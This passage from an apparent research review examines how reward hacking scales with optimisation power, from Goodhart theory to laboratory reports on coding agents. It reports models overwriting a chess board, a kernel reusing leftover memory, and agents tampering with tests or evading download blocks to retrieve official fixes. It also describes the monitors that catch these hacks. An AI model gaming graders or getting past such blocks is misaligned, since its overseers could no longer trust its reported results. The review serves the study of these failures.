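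Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, turn this into a formula. Suppose the scores of correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, those of wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w, and both are normally distributed. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with n and eventually falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

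n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

With a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, and a gap of 2 between the means, n* is about 3,000. A test with n = 100 would probably show only improvement. If the developers then improved the reward model and widened the gap to 3, n* would rise to about 66 million. This would delay the decline but not prevent it, because wrong answers would still have the wider spread.

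Yano and colleagues looked for this pattern in real scores. They used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and in some cases accuracy did rise and then fall. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) also reports that accuracy drops at large n on three standard benchmarks.

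Overrating noisy answers is only one way for a proxy to fail under pressure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four, which depend on scale in different ways:

- Regressional: selecting for the proxy also selects for its error, as in the table above. This happens at any scale, and the gap grows with harder selection.
- Extremal: selection reaches cases unlike those in which the proxy was a good guide. This depends heavily on scale, since a weak optimiser may never get that far.
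- Causal: acting on the measure breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher simply changes the grades. A policy needs suitable actions for this, so new tools can matter more than extra attempts.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the measure. In a well-known story about colonial India, people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The agent has to be able to work out what the measure rewards, so this depends on its abilities.

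### The shape of the error

Extreme selection can help or fail depending on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Stock returns are a familiar heavy-tailed example.

An answer can get a proxy reward of at least 10 from a huge error alone, or from a true value and an error that both exceed 5. The true value again follows the standard normal distribution. If the error does too, the chance that it exceeds 10 is about 8 in 10²⁴, while the chance that both parts exceed 5 is about 8 in 10¹⁴, so a very high score is good evidence of a high true value. If instead the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³, the error exceeds 10 once in 1,000 answers, while both parts exceed 5 only about twice in a billion. Nearly every very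 high score then comes from a huge error on an ordinary answer.

When errors are heavy-tailed, the largest error also grows much larger with more attempts. With the 1/x³ tail, it is typically around 10 in 1,000 answers and around 100 in a million. With normally distributed errors, it rises only from about 3.2 to 4.9. A small experiment can therefore badly underestimate how large the errors will get.

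Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. Write the proxy reward as T + E, true value plus error, and keep only outputs whose proxy reward is at least m. As m rises, the average true value of those outputs falls back to the average over all outputs if the following conditions hold:

- T and E are independent, and T has a finite average.
- E is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. It means roughly that when the sum of two errors is huge, one of them is responsible for nearly all of it.
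- T has a sufficiently lighter tail, so that m^p · Pr(T > m)/Pr(E > m) tends to zero for some p greater than 1.

Extreme selection then achieves nothing. But the average true value rises without limit if T and E are independent, T has a finite average and no upper limit, and E has a tail so light that Pr(E > m + 1)/Pr(E > m) tends to zero as m grows.

The common safeguard of penalising a policy for moving away from the original model has the same weakness. Developers often measure this distance by KL divergence, a statistic that compares two probability distributions. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the original model but occasionally produces an output with an enormous score, though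 the theorem does not show that training would find it.

"Catastrophic" here means that the true value ends up no better than without optimisation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, as opposed to the strong form, where it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct an example of the strong form by dropping the assumption that the error is independent of the true value. Large heavy-tailed errors then occur mainly where the true value is low, so optimising the proxy drives the true value to its minimum.

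Light tails do not guarantee safety either if the error depends on the true value. Let T and E be jointly normal with averages of zero, variances A and B, and covariance C. At a proxy reward of m, the expected true value is

m · (A + C)/(A + B + 2C).

Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the true value rises with m as long as A is greater than B. But if A = 1, B = 4 and the covariance C = −1.5, the expected true value is −m/4, so harder selection lowers it. A negative covariance is plausible when effort spent on impressing the grader is taken away from the task.

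Kwa and colleagues give another counterexample, in which the grader is accurate about very good and very bad answers but noisy about mediocre ones. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, the highest scores go to mediocre answers that the grader happened to overrate, so extreme selection does not improve quality.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both appeared light-tailed, although one result on random text was ambiguous. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the tests measured the spread of scores, not of errors. Earlier experiments had found over-optimisation with reward models, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent. The shape of the tail therefore helps explain what could happen, but on its own it is a poor guide to whether a given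 reward is safe.

The heavy-tail theorem also does not apply to graders that give only 0 or 1, as unit tests usually do, because their errors have an upper limit. A hack can then score no higher than a correct answer, so the outcome depends on which of the two becomes more common.

### Hacks that take skill

Some hacks are rare because they are difficult. Suppose a hack takes five independent steps and the policy gets each step right 10% of the time. The hack then succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. If the policy improves to 40% per step, the hack succeeds about once in 100 attempts, which raises the expected number of successes as much as making about 1,000 times as many attempts would.

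This makes a difficult hack seem to appear suddenly. Even the weak policy had some chance of using the flaw, though one too small to notice. Real steps are not independent, and a model that can spot and correct its own mistakes will do better than the formula suggests. Still, the success rate of any hack with many steps should rise steeply over some range of ability.

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, found a hack of this kind when it built an agent to speed up programs for graphics processors. The evaluation ran a reference program and then the agent's program, and compared their outputs. One of the agent's programs did no computation and reused memory where the reference program had left the correct answer. A policy that couldn't write a working program for a graphics processor would have had almost no chance of earning that reward.

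In Rad and colleagues' model, training can never create a behaviour whose initial probability is exactly zero. But Wahi notes that a language model normally gives every permitted sequence of words some probability. A behaviour that training fails to find is therefore usually improbable rather than impossible, and developers can make training more likely to find it by starting from a more capable model or by training for longer.

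### Looking for the flaw

A policy can also search for a flaw instead of finding it by chance. Palisade Research asked language models to beat a strong chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, both early reasoning models, sometimes replaced the engine with a dummy version or overwrote the board with a winning position. Random changes to files would almost never have produced these results. The models had to work out what counted as a win and what they could change.

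A model that thinks about how its grader works may easily notice a flaw that thousands of blind attempts would miss. If a model does this kind of thinking in 1% of attempts, and finds and uses a flaw in 10% of those, it hacks in one attempt in 1,000, even if the chance of writing the same hack by accident is one in a trillion. The rate depends on how easily the model can notice the flaw by reading the tests or guessing what they check.

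The rates of different flaws also stop being independent. A model that earns a reward by examining the grader on one problem can use the same habit to exploit quite different flaws in others. If the developers repair the first flaw, the habit remains, and the exposure of every other flaw the model could notice stays high. The earlier calculation does not account for this because it treats the flaws as separate.

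EleutherAI's experiment with planted flaws fits this account, since its models were slow to learn the hacks unless the prompt told them to look for them. But being told to look is different from developing the habit in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether RL itself encourages models to think about their graders. Evidence on that has to come from the laboratory reports.

### When greater competence wins

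All these mechanisms make hacks easier to reach, but a stronger optimiser also becomes better at solving the task. Once it can get the full reward by solving the task as intended, a hack may not increase its reward.

Rad and colleagues analyse this for pass-or-fail graders. Let J be the share of correct answers that the grader accepts minus the share of bad answers that it accepts, its false-positive rate. If b is the share of answers that are bad, σ is the standard deviation of the reward and η sets the speed of training, then

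db/dt = −η · (J/σ) · b²(1 − b)².

Bad answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. A poor grader with a positive J slows learning but does not change the final result. Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the reward while training a small model to write Python. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grader errors, likewise finds that these errors multiply the learning signal by J.

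The result also seems to hold for some real tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on test suites that accept too many programs but still separate correct programs from incorrect ones on average. In all three model families, training did not amplify the incorrect programs that the tests accepted.

But J is an average, and a policy can learn to produce exactly the bad answers that the grader accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a grader that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly correct working, and their accuracy levelled off below that of normal training. When it was "python", they wrote imitation code with an arbitrary number as its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The collapse could happen even when the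 false-positive rate started out very low, because that rate rose as the policy learned what to write.

If a grader only slightly favours a hack, the hack may take a long run to become noticeable. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of correct answers, 10% of ordinary wrong answers and every instance of one rare hack. In the simplest model of selection, the ratio between two kinds of answer changes exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between their acceptance rates. Correct answers then gain on ordinary wrong ones at a rate of 0.85, while the hack gains on correct answers at a rate of only 0.05. If the hack starts out a million times rarer than correct answers, it takes about 50 times as long to catch up with them as they take to grow from 10% to 90% of the non-hack answers, so a short run would look like an unqualified success. In practice the hack could take even longer, because the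 policy seldom samples a rare answer.

If the grader accepts hacks and correct answers equally often, the outcome depends more on which the policy can produce. Extend the earlier example by supposing that the honest solution takes 20 steps, and that the policy tries the five-step hack in 1% of attempts and the honest solution in the rest:

| Chance of getting each step right | Attempts that end in a successful hack | Attempts that end in an honest solution |
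|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 million | almost none |
| 50% | 1 in 3,200 | about 1 in a million |
| 90% | 0.6% | 12% |
| 99% | 1% | 81% |

The weakest policy rarely completes either the hack or the honest solution. When the policy has a 50% chance of success at each step, successful hacks are about 300 times as common as honest solutions, so training will tend to reinforce the hack. Above about 74%, honest solutions are more common, and the hacked share would shrink in Moya and colleagues' three-answer model. Hacking is therefore most likely at an intermediate level of ability, when the policy can manage the hack but not the task.

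Training should favour honest solutions if the policy produces them more often than hacks, the grader accepts them at least as readily, and they can earn the full reward. It should favour hacks if the policy can't find an honest solution or the grader rewards hacks more. Hacks also keep their advantage when the score has no practical ceiling, as with a program's speed or a reward model's rating, because a hack may always be able to score a little higher than honest work.

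Developers also tend to change the problems as the policy improves. Under GRPO, a problem on which every attempt passes gives no training signal, so developers have good reason to replace it with a harder one. If the honest solution to the new problem takes 40 steps, the policy needs to get about 88% of steps right before honest solutions become more common than the hack. A policy that had stopped hacking on the old problems could easily start again on the new ones.

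## What happens when the reward stays fixed and only the optimiser grows?

Researchers can test most directly whether a larger optimiser finds flaws that a smaller one missed by keeping a flawed reward fixed, varying one part of the training set-up and measuring the true reward separately. They have done this in simulators, with reward models and with language models as graders. Longer training did harm in most of these experiments, but the effect of model size was much less consistent.

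### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this kind in 2022. They built nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated tasks, and could measure the true reward because they had defined it themselves. In the traffic task, the policy drives a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID-19 task, it tightens or relaxes social-distancing rules in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. The other two tasks are to fly a plane in the Atari game Riverraid and to choose insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

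For each proxy, they trained networks of different sizes. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

| Task | What was wrong with the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes, abruptly |
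| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes, abruptly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, but not abruptly |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, Pan and colleagues saw a phase transition, where the policy's behaviour changed qualitatively and the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size.

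One of these transitions happened on a highway that cars join from a ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second. If one more car merges and everyone slows to 27, the average speed is 27. If that car stays stopped on the ramp, the average speed of all 21 cars is about 28.6. Stopping therefore gives a higher proxy reward, even though the stopped car never completes its commute.

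Stopping a car is a simple policy, so the small networks were probably able to represent it but seldom learned it in training. Pan and colleagues do not examine why.

Two of the other failures look more like ordinary trade-offs than like the car stuck on the ramp. When the COVID-19 proxy left out political cost, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the true reward fell because strict rules are unpopular when few people are visibly ill. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used so much more insulin that the treatment cost more overall, even after counting the emergency visits it avoided. A government that could ignore criticism, or a patient with good insurance, might well prefer the larger network's policy, even though it does worse under the true reward that Pan and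 colleagues chose.

### Where nothing went wrong

Of the four proxies that measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, only one led to a drop, compared with four of the five that measured something different or covered only part of the road. Nine hand-built examples are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a policy that gets better at everything the designers care about will usually score well even if the weights are somewhat off.

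The remaining case, Riverraid, is more surprising. The proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, but the true reward was the game's score, which a player earns partly by destroying enemies. Getting better at the proxy did not lower the larger networks' scores, because they steered better, survived much longer and collected points for passing checkpoints. Some agents exploited an unplanned bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation continues, but Pan and colleagues do not report that this became more common with network size.

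Proxies that were very highly correlated with the true reward did not lead to hacking, but a merely positive correlation did not prevent it. Most of the harmful proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, the exception being average speed on the merging highway, which was negatively correlated. The correlation was also lower at the end of training than in the first 1%, so an early check would have made the proxy look better than it was.

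Pan and colleagues also varied three other parts of optimisation power:

- Training steps. In Riverraid, with too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised both rewards and then raised the proxy while the true reward fell. This appears to be the same proxy that did no harm when only the size of the network changed. If so, longer training exposed a flaw that larger networks had not.
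- Precision of actions. In the traffic task, they rounded the car's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer control lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward roughly the same.
- Quality of observations. In the COVID-19 task, more testing gave the policy better information about infections. The proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell slightly.

The tests of actions and observations fit the claim less well than the test of training steps. A stronger optimiser that found better ways to exploit the reward should have earned a higher proxy reward, but proxy reward hardly rose in the action and observation tests.

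### Over-optimising a reward model

The decline is much smoother when the proxy is a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed a true reward they could measure thousands of times. Human raters would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead, which they called the gold reward model. They used it to choose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy reward models, of three million to three billion parameters, on those choices. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores. The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing, which is over-optimisation.

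They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Let R be the gain in gold score over the original policy. The curves that fitted best were

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for RL.

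The coefficient α sets how much the policy gains as it moves away from its starting point, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces that gain. Each method has its own values for both. The RL formula is not meant for distances very close to zero, where its slope becomes infinite.

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would come at a KL divergence of 4, or the best of about 150 answers. The gain would disappear at a KL divergence of 16, or the best of about 24 million answers.

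For RL, the gain falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance at which it peaks. Without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the distance d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the formula held that far, a run about 2.7 times as long as the best one would end with a policy no better than the original. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

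Unlike Pan and colleagues' phase transitions, this decline gave some warning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. A small experiment can reveal such a later decline, but only if somebody measures the true reward and notices its gains shrinking. The proxy score alone would not help, and Gao and colleagues found it harder to model than the gold score.

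Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores. The RL fits could use the same α for every size, so β accounted for the improvement. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

The size of the policy mattered much less. Gao and colleagues optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and had less to gain, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to over-optimise sooner. They suggest that it may begin with a better model of the human demonstrations, without optimising harder against the reward model, but note that two sizes are too few to rule out a trend.

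The gold model is an imperfect substitute for people, and it resembles the proxies trained on its labels. Any flaw they share does not show up in the gold score, so the results give only a lower bound on over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues add that their systems were not powerful enough to act adversarially against the reward model, and that such behaviour might break the smooth trend.

### How much optimisation a fixed reward can support

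A reward model trained on a limited amount of data can guide a policy only so far. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out a limit in a simplified model. Suppose the true rewards of all possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ, and that each answer has a probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. If the training data contains M comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most K from the original, its expected gain in true reward is at most

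σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The term in K is the familiar square-root growth with KL divergence. The other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contains no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM. The limit on that answer's quality has the same form as for best-of-n.

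If pM is 10,000, the data term is about 9.9. Beyond a KL divergence of 9.9, a stronger optimiser cannot raise the limit on the true reward. Doubling the useful KL divergence would take about 20,000 times as many comparisons. Once the true reward has reached its limit, any further rise in the proxy score comes from the proxy's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The theorem sets a ceiling on the true reward but does not imply that the reward must fall after reaching it. Whether it falls depends on which outputs the proxy overrates.

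### Longer training against a language-model grader

More recent experiments use language models as graders. In rubric-based RL, the grader checks each answer against a list of criteria written for that prompt, such as whether a medical answer mentions a particular warning sign. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using the fairly weak GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Three much stronger models then checked the same answers against the same criteria.

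Every 25 training steps, the team calculated what share of the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit, weighted by importance, was rejected by all three stronger judges. This exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the science questions. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the medical policy improved until step 200 but had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, a decline that the training reward did not reflect.

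Longer training clearly made the exploitation worse, but there is little sign that it uncovered new kinds of flaw. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from their four main runs. In about a third of them, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement. In another third, it credited something the answer left unsaid, and in most of the rest it accepted a related idea or the right general topic as enough. These proportions hardly changed during training. The categories are broad, so new exploits within one of them would not show up, but the policy seems mostly to have exploited the same kinds of flaw more often.

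An existing hack that becomes more common can lower the true reward as much as a new one, but only a new hack is evidence that a stronger optimiser finds flaws that a weaker one misses. In Gao and colleagues' curves, a falling gold score could likewise mean either that the policy is exploiting new errors or that it is exploiting old ones more.

### Larger language models

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. At all three sizes, the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger policies gave better answers, as scored by the stronger judges, but their share of false credits grew just as the small policy's had. This suggests that model size was not the driver of exploitation in that setting.

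This evidence is limited because the team trained each size only once, and the largest policy was less than five times the size of the smallest. More importantly, the flaws were easy to find. GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in about one in ten of its judgments when the team tested it on medical answers from the original seven-billion-parameter model. Even the smallest policy had plenty of errors to exploit from the start, so the experiment could not show whether a larger policy would find rarer flaws.

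*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which revisits a set of small grid-based safety tests, reports a similar result. Small models found the flaw easily, and the hacking persisted in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The paper's explanation is that the models were competent enough at the start to find a strategy that earned some reward, and settled on it before discovering the safe one.

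EleutherAI had the opposite problem with its library of about 750 coding problems. It trained mainly Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and compared their scores from the exploitable graders with those from a secure one. In one run, the gap between these scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the inadequate tests missed. The slow learning persisted across many variations of RL.

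To find out why, the team fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's smaller GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The models were about equally able to find exploits, but GPT-OSS was much more inclined to use them. This difference followed model family rather than size, and someone comparing models of different sizes from different families could easily confuse the two effects.

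The language-model experiments that found little effect of size covered a narrow range of sizes, typically a factor of two to five. Pan and colleagues covered a factor of at least 100 and found harm in more than half of their cases, but their networks were small and trained from scratch on one task. A language model has learned a great deal before RL begins, and a larger one may start out closer to both the hack and the honest solution. Neither kind of experiment shows what a language model 100 times larger would do with the same flawed reward.

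### Better graders

Replacing the grader had a much larger effect than enlarging the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained the seven-billion-parameter policy with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. This grader agreed with the stronger judges on about 92% of criteria, compared with 83% for GPT-4o-mini on medical answers and 76% on science answers. The exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. The policy kept most of its HealthBench gain to the end.

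However, a better grader cannot fix a bad rubric. The three stronger judges preferred the trained policy's medical answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less accurate and less relevant. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors or content it should avoid.

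*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) separated the flaw from the training more cleanly by using a task with a true reward that could be computed exactly. The model had to explain why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request by citing which of the request's ten features were responsible. One flawed grader gave full credit if the cited features were enough to determine the decision. It didn't penalise extra features, so citing all ten always earned full credit.

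After 150 training steps, a policy with four billion parameters scored 0.940 on the proxy, but its true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In one late example, it cited eight features when only three mattered. In two control runs trained on the exact reward for the same number of steps, true reward rose to 0.838 and 0.905. The extra training was therefore harmful only when combined with the flaw in the proxy.

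Other imperfect graders had different effects. One checked only whether the model named the right decision. Soon every attempt passed, and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. A grader that was missing one of the access rules did no measurable harm, and neither did a language-model judge. Both scored some answers wrongly but ranked most pairs of answers correctly, and training depended on the ranking.

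The size of the damage proved hard to reproduce. Arunkumar and colleagues measured it as the shortfall in true reward compared with a run on the exact reward. This shortfall averaged 0.218 in the original experiment. It appeared again in all ten further runs, which used different software and two models, but ranged only from 0.017 to 0.096. Several attempts to explain the difference failed.

One result does fit the idea that a policy needs some competence before it can exploit a flaw. With Phi-3.5-mini, more supervised training before RL raised the starting true reward from 0.672 to 0.764, and the damage rose from 0.017, which could have been chance, to 0.087. But this is a single comparison, and no policy in the study had more than four billion parameters.

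A grader's error rate does not reliably predict how much harm it will do. In one of Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the grader also accepted answers close to the correct one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, so the model had little left to learn from and its accuracy levelled off. When the accepted errors were lopsided around the correct value, training could collapse, even though the symmetrical version accepted strictly more wrong answers and led only to a plateau. Developers who repair rewards one flaw at a time can therefore make a grader more harmful by closing only part of a gap.

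### Repairing the reward and then scaling up

We found no experiment that repairs a reward at small scale and then trains a larger optimiser on it. Most of the experiments above use flaws that the researchers planted or already knew about, so we cannot tell from them how many hard-to-find flaws remain in an ordinary reward after a few rounds of repair. Gao et al. and Mahmoud et al. studied naturally occurring errors, but left them in place while the policy trained.

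Some experiments do repair the reward without enlarging the optimiser. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers often collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model and then train the policy again. Gao and colleagues used their RL formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds divide the total distance d equally and α and β stay the same, the final gain is

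R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Each new round helps less than the one before. The second round adds 0.69βd, while the fourth adds 0.29βd.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a seven-billion-parameter gold reward model. Over-optimisation generally shrank from round to round, particularly when the reward model trained on data from every round so far. For most methods the gains diminished after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method. Policies that built on the previous round's policy often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, while those that restarted from the original model were more robust. These methods helped, but the policy stayed the same size throughout, so the experiment did not test whether they would still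 work with a stronger one.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to repairing individual flaws. A model is given a set of regulations and writes a plan, which a simulator scores. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a written rule to close it, and later plans that break the rule receive no reward. In 32 settings based on real regulations, with later amendments removed, RL rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that those amendments had closed. A model that was given its own growing list of patches but was not trained found 43%.

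The team extended five of these runs from 10 rounds to 100. The best scores usually came early, but the policy kept finding loopholes to the end. Many later plans reused the same underlying trick in a form that complied with the wording of the patches. This fits Yudkowsky's warning about patching, since many of the patches left the underlying cause in place.

Liu and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about scale. The policy's pretraining data may have included descriptions of the real loopholes, and in 20 invented settings, sampling many plans from the model before RL found more of the planted loopholes than RL did (61% against 52%). Separate runs with models of four and nine billion parameters each rediscovered about 52% of the real loopholes. No run applied the patches made for a small model to a larger one.

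Another approach is to attack the reward before training on it. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a model to write a useless answer that met as many of a rubric's criteria as possible. The same model also wrote an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer did not beat the useless one by a clear margin, the system revised the rubric, up to twice. Nearly 99% of the model-written rubrics failed the first test.

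The full method raised scores on a medical benchmark by 10.9 points for a 9-billion-parameter model and 12.4 points for a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with training on unrepaired rubrics. But the method also improved the training tasks, and the adversary accounted for only 2.7 points of the smaller model's gain. If the adversary could still beat a rubric after two repairs, Dai and colleagues trained on it anyway because it was better than the original. They trained the two models in separate runs, so the comparison does not show whether repairs that suit the smaller model would protect the larger one.

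EleutherAI had planned something close to the missing experiment. Its exploits range from trivial to difficult, and it wanted to learn, among other things, how far removing only the easy ones would suppress hacking. It couldn't test this because it had no RL run that reliably learned to hack.

A full test would train a small policy on an ordinary reward, fix the reward to block every hack that appeared, and then train a much larger policy on the fixed reward. The small policy would also have to continue training on the fixed reward, to separate the effect of size from that of extra training time. Training a large policy on the original reward would show how much the fixes had helped.

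## What have AI laboratories reported from their own training runs?

AI developers carry out a rough version of this test whenever they train a new model. They repair the graders that earlier models hacked, then train for longer, on harder tasks or with more tools. Their runs are far larger than those in the controlled experiments. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, describes a run of 10,400 steps with 512 attempts per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in total, roughly 70 times as many as in Lyu and colleagues' run. But developers rarely change one thing at a time, and they choose what to publish.

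### Coding agents that look up the answer

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, comes closest to supporting both parts of the claim, that reward hacks tend to appear when training is scaled up and that early experiments miss the flaws behind them. It describes training a version of the team's coding model to fix real bugs in software projects. The team rewarded the agent for completing the task and penalized it for running out of turns or formatting commands badly.

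The team knew about one flaw before training began, the same leak that Gui removed. Copied projects included later versions that contained the official fix. The team deleted these versions and the stored links to GitHub, the website where programmers had shared the projects.

In the later stages of RL, the agent tried to get the same information in other ways, by reconnecting its copy of the project to GitHub, downloading a fresh copy, or fetching the project's history with general-purpose download tools. Agents need the internet to install packages and read documentation, so instead of switching it off, the team blocked any command that contained both a link to a project and a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget", and told the agent that the action was prohibited. After reading transcripts, the team concluded that the new rule had effectively eliminated the hacking.

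The team also plotted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bug-fixing tasks, against training steps with and without the blocker. Without the blocker, the agent learned to retrieve the official fixes as it became more capable, so its score was no longer good evidence of debugging skill. The agent trained with the blocker learned to work on problems for longer, and its average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130.

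The first part of the claim fits this case well. The team closed the route that earlier agents had used, and the remaining routes took more initiative to find. But the first repair left the underlying cause in place, because the official fix was still online and the agent could still go online. The repair itself may also have prompted the search for other routes, since the agent had little reason to try them while the easy one was open. It is therefore hard to say how much of the new hacking came from longer training. Counting how often early checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) tried the same commands would help separate the effect of longer training from that of the repair.

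Similar hacks turned up again in the team's later work. For the Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team removed later versions from project histories and disabled internet access for tasks that didn't need it. It then used an automated review to look for suspicious behaviour by another model, Qwen-Turbo, on its training tasks. Some of the results were:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Share of those that passed the tests |
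|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30% | 52% |
| Searching the project's history | 21% | 57% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8% | 41% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7% | 62% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4% | 72% |

Retrieving the solution from elsewhere seemed to help, but the behaviours that relied on leaks in the project files no longer did. These are only weak correlations. An agent may be more likely to tamper with the tests when it is stuck on a hard problem, which would lower the pass rate for tampering even if tampering sometimes worked.

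The last behaviour had an exposure of about 3%, since 4.3% of attempts retrieved a solution and 72% of those passed. At that rate, a sample of 150 attempts would almost certainly contain an example, so the hack was easy to find by the time the team measured it. It could have been much rarer in an earlier policy.

The team next trained Qwen-Turbo with a monitor that examined the commands, network use and edits in each attempt. If an attempt matched a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the page where a programmer had originally submitted the fix, the team reduced its reward. After each stretch of training, another AI agent looked through recent transcripts for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the list. On average over three sets of bug-fixing tasks, the results were:

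| Outcome | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests with no suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
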